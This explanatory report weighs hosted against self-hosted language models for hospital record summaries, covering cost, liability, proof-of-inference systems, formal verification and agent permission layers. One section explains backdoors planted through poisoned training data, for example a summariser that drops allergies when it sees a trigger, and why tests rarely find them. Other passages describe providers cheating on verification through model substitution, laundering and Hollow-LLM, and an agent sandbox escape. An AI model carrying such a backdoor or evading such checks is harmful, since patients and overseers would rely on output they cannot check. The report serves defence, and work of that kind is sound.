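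Paying per use is far cheaper at the volumes hospitals have reported. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for its hosted GLM-5.2, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Anthropic charges $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. The conversations in Brussels total about 36,000 a year. If each one involves four requests, with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, a conversation costs 13 cents with hosted GLM-5.2 and 50 cents with Opus 4.8. The yearly bill would be about $4,700 with GLM-5.2 or $18,000 with Opus 4.8.

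The hospital's own B300 server would cost $203,000 a year, excluding staff. Hiring two engineers at $150,000 each, so that one could cover for the other, would bring the total to $503,000. The hospital would need to run about a million conversations a year to match the price per conversation of Opus 4.8, and about 3.9 million to match that of hosted GLM-5.2.

The main reason is that the server would be idle most of the time. The Brussels machine can handle about two requests a second, or 63 million a year, and under the same assumptions the assistant uses about 0.2% of that. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) finds that once the hardware and model are fixed, the real cost of self-hosting depends mainly on the rate of requests, and that public cost calculators leave this rate out. Brussels gets more from its server by also using it for clinical coding, research and training other models.

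Estimates that favour self-hosting usually assume that the machine is heavily used. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) found that small models pay for themselves within about three months, while the largest can take between four months and almost six years. The paper counts only hardware and electricity, and assumes that the server works at full capacity during business hours. Its formula also assumes twice as much output as input. A summariser reads far more than it writes, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, so the formula overstates the cost of using a hosted service for summarising. Hosted prices have also fallen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cost three times as much per token as Opus 4.8 does.

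Quality affects the comparison too. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron for two four-week periods. The developer first used hosted Claude Opus models, then used compressed GLM models on company hardware. Self-hosting cost 40% less if the developer shared the hardware with others, and 44% more if the company reserved it for this work. Repairs made up 75% of the developer's saved code changes with GLM and 46% with Claude. The study had only one subject and changed the coding software along with the model, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the model.

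Smaller set-ups are much cheaper. Griot and colleagues think a hospital could buy or rent enough hardware to run a lighter model for under $50,000, and that such models now do comparably well on many summarising tasks. In Magdeburg, 64 of the 91 respondents to Grünig and colleagues' survey rated the reliability and speed of the hospital's single-chip server extremely or moderately high. But even with a free server, the two engineers would cost far more than the $18,000 bill for Opus 4.8, so a hospital of this size should self-host for control and not expect to save money.

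### Keeping a model that works

Developers routinely retire hosted models. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Each time this happens, a hospital using the retired model has to test a replacement. If a clinician needs ten minutes to compare a summary with a record, checking 200 summaries takes about 33 hours, or 67 hours of staff time if two clinicians check each one. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can choose when to do this work, or skip a version.

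A government can also interrupt a hosted service. The US export restrictions on Anthropic models in 2026 made foreign customers' access depend on officials they had no contract with. A European hospital that lost its model this way would probably have no claim under Anthropic's terms. If the hospital had already installed GLM-5.2, its summariser would keep running despite a similar restriction on Z.ai.

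Self-hosting gives less protection against other kinds of government action. A restriction on chips could prevent the hospital from replacing a broken one, and its own government could ban hospitals from using Chinese models.

The hospital also has no guarantee of getting the next version on the same terms. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, reports that GLM-5.3's licence contains a new clause for users with very high revenue, while a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, kept the MIT licence. Hardly any hospital would reach that revenue, but Z.ai could add broader conditions to a later model or stop publishing weights. The hospital's summariser would then work as well as before but fall further behind newer models over time.

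### Behaviour hidden in the weights

The fingerprint shows that the hospital has the developer's file, and the tests show how the model behaves on the sampled records. Neither can rule out a backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone has trained the model to show only in response to a particular trigger. A backdoored summariser might work perfectly until a record contained a certain phrase, and then leave out the patient's allergies.

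Research in 2025 and 2026 has made this risk more credible. Researchers have planted backdoors by adding a small amount of poisoned text to a model's training data, which means someone outside the developer could do it. They have also built tools that detect some backdoors from traces in the model's weights or output. No tool can reliably show that a model has no backdoors, because nobody yet understands a large model's weights well enough to predict everything it will do.

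Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a trigger that makes a model misbehave. If one record in 10,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 200 records has only a 2% chance of including it. An attacker could also choose a trigger that never occurs in normal records. GLM-5.2 has a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens, which allows about 3.7 quadrillion three-token sequences. Trying them all at the Brussels server's two requests a second would take 59 million years. Real detection methods are much more efficient than trying every sequence, but they rely on assumptions about what the trigger or the bad behaviour looks like.

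Hosted models can contain backdoors too, and their customers have less chance of finding them, because open weights allow thousands of outside researchers to look. The hospital's best protection is to limit what the model can do. Without an internet connection, a backdoored summariser can't send records to anyone. If it leaves allergies out of a summary, a separate program that copies the allergy list straight from the record would make the omission harmless. An agent that can send email or change prescriptions has many more ways to do damage, so the hospital has to trust its weights much more.

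### Who pays when a self-hosted model fails

The MIT licence supplies the model "as is", disclaims every warranty and excludes the authors' liability, so the hospital has practically no contractual claim against Z.ai if GLM-5.2 writes a bad summary.

For the hospital, that is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. In the earlier $2 million example, with a 2% yearly chance of a loss, the right to claim was worth at most $2,400 a year under a vendor's standard terms and as much as $28,400 a year under the negotiated contract, which would have paid $1.42 million. The hospital also gives up the uncapped copyright indemnity, but a program that summarises the hospital's own notes is unlikely to lead a publisher to sue.

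The patient may lose more because of the EU's exemption for non-commercial open-source software, though Z.ai might not qualify. The patient could argue that the free release was part of Z.ai's business, since Z.ai is a listed company with revenue of $105 million in 2025 and sells access to the same model. The patient could also argue that weights published without the training data are not open-source software. Courts have not settled either point, and a European patient might struggle to collect a judgment from a company in Beijing. In practice the patient will sue the hospital, which may be liable as a manufacturer if it built the summariser itself.

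The EU AI Act can add to the hospital's duties. It makes the provider of an AI system responsible for duties such as documentation and, for high-risk systems, risk management. A company that retrains a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this normally happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai used about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train GLM-4.7, its December 2025 model. A server with eight H200s running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 15 years to perform a third of those operations, so ordinary retraining at a hospital would stay far below the threshold.

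The hospital's purpose for the model is more likely to create such duties. If it uses a general-purpose model in a medical device that needs outside approval, it can become the provider of a high-risk system even if it doesn't change the model's weights. A tool that only summarises may not count as high-risk, but one that recommends treatments probably would. If the hospital used a finished product instead, most of these duties would fall on the vendor.

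Companies sell support for open models, so defenders of self-hosting can argue that the hospital still has someone to hold responsible. A support contract can promise a quick response to a breakdown, tested security patches and spare parts, all of which are easy to check. It is much less likely to cover what the model writes. NVIDIA packages GLM-5.2 for its customers, but its *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* states that the company neither owns nor developed the model. A support company that did not train the model has little reason to promise accurate summaries, and would probably cap its damages much as vendors of hosted models do.

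A hospital in the EU could get more protection by buying a finished summariser that a vendor installs on the hospital's own server. The vendor would be the manufacturer of the whole product, including the open-weight model inside it, and could not use the free-software exemption because it sells the product. The records would stay in the hospital, and an injured patient would have a second company to sue. However, the vendor would control the updates again, unless the contract allowed the hospital to keep a version that worked.

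## Proving which model produced an answer

A vendor that controls a summariser's updates can also replace the model inside it, and the hospital sees only the summaries. Audits suggest that hosted models often differ from what their providers advertise. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected answers from 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The models' weights are public, so the researchers could run the originals and compare the two sets of answers with a statistical test. Eleven of the 31 services gave answers that did not match the originals.

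A mismatch does not prove that a provider cheated, because a coarser number format or a software bug can also cause one. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a routing error had sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to wrongly configured servers, including 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour. Whatever the cause, the hospital's own test results may no longer apply to the model it is using.

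Statistical tests need a reference copy of the model, so a customer of a closed model can check only whether its answers have changed over time. The tests are also less effective when a provider substitutes another model only occasionally. If it does so on a fraction q of requests, the difference between the two sets of answers is proportional to q, and the number of answers needed to detect it is proportional to 1/q². Catching a provider that substitutes on one request in ten therefore takes about 100 times as many answers as catching one that always does. Song cites evidence that such tests fail at substitution rates of 20% or less.

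### The claim to prove

Better evidence would tie each answer to the computation behind it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to be proved as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the text the hospital receives, and W is the model's weights, which the provider has fixed in advance by publishing a commitment. The prompt, x, contains the instructions and the patient's notes. The random seed, r, is needed because a model gives each possible next token a probability and usually picks one by chance, and the seed determines those picks. F is the exact procedure that produces y from W, x and r.

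The provider must not choose r. If it could, it might generate ten summaries with ten seeds and send whichever one suited it, and the equation would still hold. Sable derives the seed from a number that the customer supplies.

If the equation holds, the provider can't have used most of the shortcuts that would save it money. A smaller model or lower-precision weights would change W, dropping a patient's older notes would change x, and skipping layers would change F. Four methods can support the claim, and they differ in cost and in whom the hospital has to trust.

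### Attestation by protected hardware

Attestation is the cheapest method for a closed model. It works as follows:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the vendor's server starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. That software computes a fingerprint of the weights before using them.
3. The hospital sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The random number stops the vendor from replaying an old statement.
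4. The hospital's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the values it expects. It then sends the record, encrypted so that only the attested program can read it.

The attested program can also sign each summary, which links it to the model. The hospital still needs a source for the expected values. If the vendor keeps its code secret, the hospital needs an auditor who has read the code and can confirm that it loads the stated weights.

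Protected mode slows a busy server only slightly. Song reports that an Nvidia H100 loses 2.9% of its throughput with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one at a time. A 2.9% loss would add roughly $500 to the $18,000 yearly bill for Opus 4.8 in the earlier example.

Attestation is most vulnerable to people with physical access to the server. Since 2025, academic researchers have published several attacks in which a small device, sometimes costing less than $1,000, sits between a processor and its memory chips and records or alters the data passing between them. In some of these attacks, the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations. Anyone who has such a key can sign a false statement about what a server is running. Intel and AMD have responded that their products are not meant to stop such physical attacks.

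Such an attack would be difficult for a distant criminal, but the server's owner has physical access every day. If the hospital suspects the vendor, attestation from a machine in the vendor's building is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the machine belongs to a separate cloud company that gains nothing from a substitution.

### Fingerprints of the computation

If the model has open weights, the hospital doesn't need special hardware to check which model wrote a summary. In *TOPLOC*, a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues presented in 2025, the provider's server records the largest values from the model's last internal layer as the model writes. It packs them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token summary. Later, a checker with the same weights runs the prompt and the finished summary through the model and compares the resulting values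 with the recorded ones, allowing for small differences between chips.

Checking an answer is faster than writing it because the checker has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once. In the researchers' experiments, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms.

The hospital needs to check only a random sample, as long as the provider must supply fingerprints for every answer before learning which ones the hospital will check. If the provider substitutes another model on 5% of requests, a sample of 100 answers has a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing every substitution. The hospital could rent a server for a few hours to run the check. To avoid sending patient records to that server, it could mix realistic fictional records into its requests and check only those.

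A provider can still cheat by having a cheap model write the summary, running the finished text through the real model once, and sending the fingerprints from that run. Song calls this laundering. The fingerprints are genuine, but the real model only read the summary. To detect this, the checker must also test whether the real model would have picked those tokens. A related technique does so by giving the provider and the checker the same random seed and comparing the tokens each one picks. Song reports that it almost perfectly separates a model with 4-bit weights from the original.

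The developer of a closed model will not give customers its weights, so they cannot do any of these checks themselves.

### Re-execution with a referee

The hospital can also send the same request to two providers. If their answers match, the hospital accepts them. If they differ, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the whole computation. Both providers commit to their intermediate results, and the referee checks whether they still agreed halfway through. If they did, the referee looks at the second half, and otherwise at the first. Repeating this narrows a computation of about a million steps to a single disputed step in 20 rounds. The referee then carries out that step to see which provider got it wrong.

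The hospital only has to trust that at least one of the providers is honest. But honest providers must get identical results, and ordinary AI software does not guarantee this. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine rounds each sum to a whole number. If it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 1, and adding 100 gives 101. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100, and adding the other 0.4 still gives 100. Different chips add in different orders, so they can produce different tokens, and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

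Verde, a system of this type, therefore fixes the order of every operation. According to Song, this slows a single chip by 58–98%, so running the model with two providers would cost roughly three to four times as much as one ordinary run. Both providers would also see the patient's record, which doubles the number of companies that could leak it.

Some schemes save money by re-running only a few requests and making providers post a deposit that they lose if caught cheating. If a substitution saves the provider 2 cents and the chance of a check is 1%, the deposit must exceed $0.02 ÷ 0.01 = $2 to make cheating unprofitable. These schemes also need someone other than the provider to hold the weights, so they suit open models better than closed ones.

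### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof doesn't require a trusted chip or a second provider. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that recur in such proofs: commitments, sumchecks and lookups. A toy model with two weights can show how they work.

The toy model multiplies each of two inputs by a separate weight, adds the products, takes the square root of the sum, and rounds the result to a whole number. Its weights are 2 and 4. For the inputs 3 and 5, the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26, and the output is 5.

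Before serving any customers, the provider commits to its model's weights by publishing a fingerprint of them. It treats the two weights, 2 and 4, as the values of the line w(t) = 2 + 2t at t = 0 and t = 1. The provider can later reveal the line's value at any other point and prove that it is consistent with the fingerprint.

**Sumcheck.** The hospital wants to verify the sum without the weights. The inputs also lie on a line, x(t) = 3 + 2t. The provider multiplies the two lines and sends the result:

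g(t) = (2 + 2t)(3 + 2t) = 6 + 10t + 4t²

The hospital checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26. It then picks a random number, say 7, and asks the provider to reveal w(7), which is 16. The hospital computes x(7) = 17 from its own prompt and confirms that 16 × 17 = 272, the same as g(7).

Suppose the provider secretly used the weights 2 and 3, which give a sum of 21. It might send h(t) = (2 + t)(3 + 2t) = 6 + 7t + 2t². This passes the first check because h(0) + h(1) = 6 + 15 = 21. But h(7) is 153, and the commitment still forces the provider to reveal w(7) = 16, so the hospital calculates 272 and rejects the answer. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so if the hospital picks at random from two billion numbers, a cheating provider has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

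Sums in a real model have far more terms. Each round of the sumcheck halves the number of terms left, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

Square roots are awkward to express as additions and multiplications, so the two sides agree on a lookup table that pairs every allowed input with its correct output, rounded to a whole number. The provider can prove that the pair (26, 5) is in the table, but it cannot prove this for a false pair such as (26, 6).

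In practice the provider calculates the numbers from a fingerprint of everything it has put in the proof so far, so the hospital does not have to send random ones. The calculated numbers are unpredictable enough to serve the same purpose. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check at any time.

The toy proof leaks information about the weights. If the hospital picked 7 for one request and 3 for another, it would learn that w(7) = 16 and w(3) = 8. Two points determine a line, so the hospital could work out both weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by mixing random numbers into the values the provider reveals.

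Proofs take a lot of computation because the provider must account for every intermediate value the model computes. Solberg counts about 600 billion such values for a 16,384-token text and a model with 32 billion parameters. AI chips are also fast mainly at low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact whole numbers. These numbers wrap around at a large prime, just as 15 o'clock becomes 3 o'clock on a 12-hour clock, so a careless design would let a provider pass off one number as another. Sable prevents this by keeping the values it compares below its prime, which is about 2.1 billion.

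### From zkLLM to Sable

In 2024, the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, such proofs were mostly of academic interest. By August 2026, the start-up Attestable was reporting 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, according to Xia and colleagues. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable limited the text to 16,000 tokens and called the results early.

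Two more systems appeared in November 2026. Solberg's Sable proved 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic researchers developed with academic collaborators. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

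| | zkLLM (2024) | FlashProve (2026) | Sable (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| Longest text | 2,048 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed | 2.6 tokens per second | 111 tokens per second | 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | Not comparable | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | Under 0.2 MB | 19 MB | 111–500 MB |
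| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The speeds come from different chips and models. After adjusting for model size, Solberg finds that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per token than zkLLM, though newer hardware accounts for part of that. FlashProve's gain on a single model, Llama 4 Maverick, is larger. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds for the same number when it processes many requests together.

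Proving is much slower for a single request. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives a speed of 17 tokens per second, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens. Batches of 24 take less computing time per request, but the whole batch takes nearly four minutes. A doctor is unlikely to wait that long, so providers will mostly produce proofs after sending the answer.

#### What FlashProve checks

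By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only one token. According to Solberg, it shows that this token is the committed model's most likely continuation of the text before it. A provider could therefore write nearly all of a summary with a cheaper model and use the committed model only for the last token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than "most likely". FlashProve also does not check the random picks, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as complete.

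Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random sampling and the rule for when to stop. This is an advantage for a tool that summarises medical records, because a summary that stops before listing the patient's allergies could be dangerous.

FlashProve hides the model's weights, and its team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the protocol is secure. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the team's caution that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in that program could expose the weights, but it should not let a false proof through, because the checking program would reject the proof.

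#### What proofs would cost the hospital

Under the assumptions used earlier, the Brussels hospital's assistant handles about 144,000 requests a year. Suppose a provider served them with a 32-billion-parameter model and cut each one to 16,384 tokens, the longest text that Sable has proved. Each proof takes 398 seconds and costs about 28 cents at the same chip price. Proving every request would cost about $40,000 a year, more than eight times the $4,700 bill for hosted GLM-5.2.

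Proving a random 1% of the answers would cost about $400. The sample is chosen after the provider has delivered the answers, and the provider can't construct a valid proof for an answer that the committed model did not write. Even if it substituted another model on only 1% of requests, its chance of escaping all 1,440 checks would be 0.99¹⁴⁴⁰, or about one in two million. Random checks seem affordable now for open models of moderate size. Because they take place after delivery, they work mainly by deterring the provider.

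### The model in the proof and the model in the advertisement

Exact proofs need exact arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve both replace the original model with a version that uses whole numbers. This version does not behave exactly like the original. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Many of the mismatches are probably harmless, such as a choice between two similar words. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

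The provider also has to serve the whole-number version, since a proof about that version does not cover an answer from the original. When handling 32 requests at once, Sable's version writes at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version and takes 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. The hospital should run its 200-summary test on the version it will receive, because small changes in general test scores give little indication of whether a model still copies drug doses correctly.

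Song avoids the substitute model by proving randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary computation, with an allowance for rounding errors. The provider can then serve the original model at nearly full speed, but the guarantee is looser. At the default setting, just under half of the computation or half of the tokens could be wrong undetected. Lowering that limit to 10% means each proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic cheats, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, would exceed even the default limit. That is plausible, but a hospital with a strict contract would want the 10% limit. So far, the complete system has run at its intended settings only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, where each proof took 450 seconds.

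A commitment also has to correspond to a model that someone has tested. With Sable and an open model, the hospital can easily check this by downloading the weights, converting them with a public program and computing the fingerprint itself. With a closed model, it has to trust the provider that the fingerprint belongs to the advertised model. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model whose weights are mostly zeros or simple patterns, so that it needs very little computation. Every proof would be valid even though the answers would come from a much smaller model.

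Independent testers could fix this by demanding a proof with each answer during their tests and publishing their results next to the fingerprint. Customers could then check that their own answers carry proofs for the same fingerprint. FAR.AI's summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* reports considerable interest in this use, because test results may no longer be valid once a developer modifies the model. Constantin adds that regulators could use proofs to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models.

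### Keeping records from the provider

*NanoZK* (2026) points out that the provider still reads the prompt, as it does with any hosted model. The provider can therefore see the patient's notes. The proof conceals information, such as the model's weights, only from whoever checks it.

Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal the model's weights, which rules Sable out for closed models. Anyone who receives the proof for a batch of requests can also recover all its prompts, so if four hospitals' requests were proved together, each hospital could learn about the others' patients. The provider would have to prove each hospital's requests separately, which takes 370 seconds instead of 253 for four 4,096-token requests, or wait for a zero-knowledge version.

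Protected hardware is the practical way to hide records from the provider, because the alternatives are much slower. It encrypts the data in the server's memory, so the provider's staff cannot simply read it. Apple and Google already handle some requests from people's phones this way. Physical attacks threaten this protection too.

One alternative splits each number between two servers that must not cooperate. Suppose a patient's pulse is 72. The hospital splits it at random, sending 50 to one server and 22 to the other, so neither server sees the pulse. To multiply the pulse by 3, each server triples its own number, and the hospital adds the results, 150 and 66, to get 216. More complicated steps require the servers to exchange messages, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) identifies this communication as a large part of the overhead. The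 other alternative, homomorphic encryption, lets a single server compute on encrypted data without the key, but it also adds a lot of computation.

Neither method alone gives an outsider evidence of which model ran. *NanoZK* therefore treats hiding the prompt and proving the computation as separate tasks that a provider can combine, and the hospital would pay for both.

### What a valid proof leaves open

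A proof covers only the model's computation, and many failures happen in the software around it. In the earlier $2 million example, an update made the summariser skip older notes. If the vendor's software selected the notes before they reached the model, every summary would still come with a valid proof, because the model would have processed the shortened prompt correctly. The hospital could catch the problem only by comparing the exact prompt, x, with the patient's full record, so it should insist on seeing x.

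The same problem is greater for agents, which search databases and use other programs. A proof can show that the model read a search result, but not that the result was true.

Proving which model ran also doesn't show that its answer is good. A model with a backdoor produces valid proofs even when the trigger appears. If the summary that called a severely narrowed heart valve "moderate" had come with a valid proof, the hospital would have known for certain which model made the mistake. That could have helped it in a dispute with the vendor, but the doctor would still have been given the wrong severity.

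## Proving how a system will behave

To rule out a wrong severity in advance, the hospital would need formal verification, which has three parts. The first is a specification, for example that every severity in the summary matches the cardiologist's report. The second is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and researchers call the part about the surroundings a world model. The third is a proof that the specification holds in every case the description allows. A small program can check each step of the proof, so the hospital does not have to trust whoever wrote it.

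### A fever alarm with two neurons

A toy network can show how this works. It takes one input, x, the number of degrees by which a patient's temperature exceeds 37 °C. Each of its two neurons multiplies x by a weight, subtracts a constant and replaces any negative result with zero:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, x − 3)

The network's score is a − b, and an alarm sounds if the score is at least 2.5. The specification requires the alarm to sound at every temperature from 39 to 41 °C, so x runs from 2 to 4.

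The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Over this range, a lies between 3 and 7, and b lies between 0 and 1. The score is therefore at least 3 − 1 = 2, which is too low to prove the specification. The alarm may still meet the specification, because the bound combines the lowest value of a, at 39 °C, with the highest value of b, at 41 °C, and no patient has both temperatures at once.

The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the range at 40 °C, where b starts to rise above zero. Between 39 and 40 °C, b is 0 and a is at least 3, so the score is at least 3. Between 40 and 41 °C, a is at least 5 and b is at most 1, so the score is at least 4. The alarm therefore sounds at every temperature in the range, including ones nobody would think to test.

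The proof assumes that the thermometer is accurate. If it can read half a degree low, a patient at 39 °C may show up as 38.5 °C. Then x is 1.5, the score is 2 and the alarm doesn't sound. An engineer who includes the thermometer's error in the description will find this counterexample. Otherwise, the proof will be valid, but the alarm may still miss a patient with a fever. The specification also covers only fever, so it doesn't require an alarm for a patient who has sepsis and a normal temperature.

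### What tools can verify today

Each neuron that might be either zero or positive can double the number of cases to check. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The best tools avoid nearly all of them. They bound each neuron with sloping lines instead of fixed numbers, which captures how neurons rise and fall together. They split the range only where the bounds are still too loose.

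The best-known early success involved networks of this size. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for 45 small networks that give pilots turn advice to avoid collisions. One property is that the network never reports that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still uses these networks as a test but allows only 116 seconds per check.

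These proofs cover only the advice. Whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on the sensors, the pilots and how fast the aircraft can turn. Some tools can verify a network together with equations for the machine it steers, but the result depends on how accurately the equations describe that machine.

In the July 2026 competition, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks varied greatly in size.

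| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone remains stable |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | About 4,000 | Rephrasing a sentence does not change its class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | About 13,000 each | The advice has the required safety properties |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A tiny change to the pixels does not change the label |
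| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing one or more pixels does not change the label |
| GLM-5.2, for comparison | 753 billion | Not in the competition |

GLM-5.2 is about 5,500 times as large as VGG-16, the largest of these networks. The competition had only 18 problems for VGG-16, and some of them let just one pixel change, so the size ratio understates how far verification has to go. The small vision transformers are a better guide to language models, which are also transformers. These vision transformers were given fewer layers because transformers are so hard to verify, and they label only about 60% of test images correctly.

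Making a network easier to verify can also make it less accurate. One set of networks in the competition was trained to sort small photos into ten categories even when every pixel was changed slightly. For the larger of two permitted changes, the standard version labelled 57% of photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would remain correct for only 35%.

The sentence filters are the closest match to the hospital's problem, and one of them screens text for medical chatbots. A language model turns a sentence and each of its rephrasings into a list of 30 numbers, which the verifier treats as a point. The verifier draws the smallest box that contains all these points, then tries to prove that the filter puts every point in the box in the same class. But a new rephrasing could fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

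Verification tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, while α,β-CROWN gave one. When a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers do not yet require a proof that a separate program could check. They accept the answer unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. Computers also round their calculations, so a property that narrowly holds in exact arithmetic might fail on a real chip.

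The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Verifying the software around a model

Nobody can verify a model as large as GLM-5.2 with these tools, but engineers can put a much smaller, verified program between the model and anything it might damage. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a permission layer for agents that type commands into a computer. The layer treats the model as untrusted, so its guarantee does not depend on which commands the model writes.

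1. The agent proposes a command. Tether runs it on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests.
2. Tether records what the command asks the operating system to do and translates this into simple actions such as read, copy and upload.
3. A policy engine written in Lean checks the actions against the policy.
4. If the policy permits all of them, Tether saves the changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

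The policy engine also tracks sensitive data. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second, because the report becomes sensitive when the inventory is copied into it. A simple list of permitted commands would either permit both uploads or block both.

To avoid missing a leak, Tether treats data as having gone everywhere it could have gone. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. This sometimes blocks harmless work. On two sets of realistic programming tasks, Tether stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs.

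Tether's scope excludes attacks through databases and background programs that it cannot trace, although it can block all access to them. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about files or networks. If a hospital labelled its records as sensitive and banned uploads of sensitive data, even a model with a backdoor could not send the records out through a command that Tether traces, but it could still write "moderate" where it should write "severe".

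The Lean proofs cover the policy, for example by showing that an agent can never use the network after reading a sensitive file. They do not cover the operating system or the software that traces commands, which the researchers tested with automatically generated inputs. Tether also assumes that an agent cannot escape its sandbox, which deserves scrutiny because the isolation around OpenAI's agents failed in July 2026. Most permission systems offer weaker guarantees. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found 11 that state their policies formally, but none whose developers had verified the code that enforces them.

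*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that guarantees of this kind depend on a correct policy, which is hard to write for agents because they can combine tools in so many ways. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a way to generate policies from an agent's written instructions. A language model drafts the policy, and an ordinary program rejects drafts that contradict themselves or have no effect. A second language model judges whether the draft means the same as the instructions, so that check is not guaranteed to be correct.

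### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees from computer files to the outside world. Before an AI system's plan takes effect, a verifier would use a world model to predict the plan's consequences and check them against a safety specification. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory eventually cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

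The verifier could prove that the probability of harm stays below some limit, instead of giving an absolute guarantee. The proposal also allows for different levels of rigour. A world model could be anything from a simulator that nobody fully understands to a set of equations derived from the laws of physics. Stricter versions would give stronger guarantees but are much harder to build.

World models can be wrong, and the risk accumulates over time. Suppose a world model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step of a plan. If the verifier proves that a 10-step plan is safe in the model, there is at least a 99% chance (0.999¹⁰) that the plan is safe in reality. For a 1,000-step plan, that minimum drops to 37%. The paper therefore suggests approving an AI system for short periods and switching to a safe mode if the verifier cannot approve the next period.

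#### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define. Whether a chatbot's advice hurts someone can depend on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A specification could instead forbid advice that the AI system itself believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

They propose using narrower substitutes. A self-driving car can have rules about speed and distance, and a system that designs medicines can have a limit on how dangerous its molecules may be. This works well for narrow tools but much less well for a general assistant, whose users may ask for anything.

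#### Modelling the world

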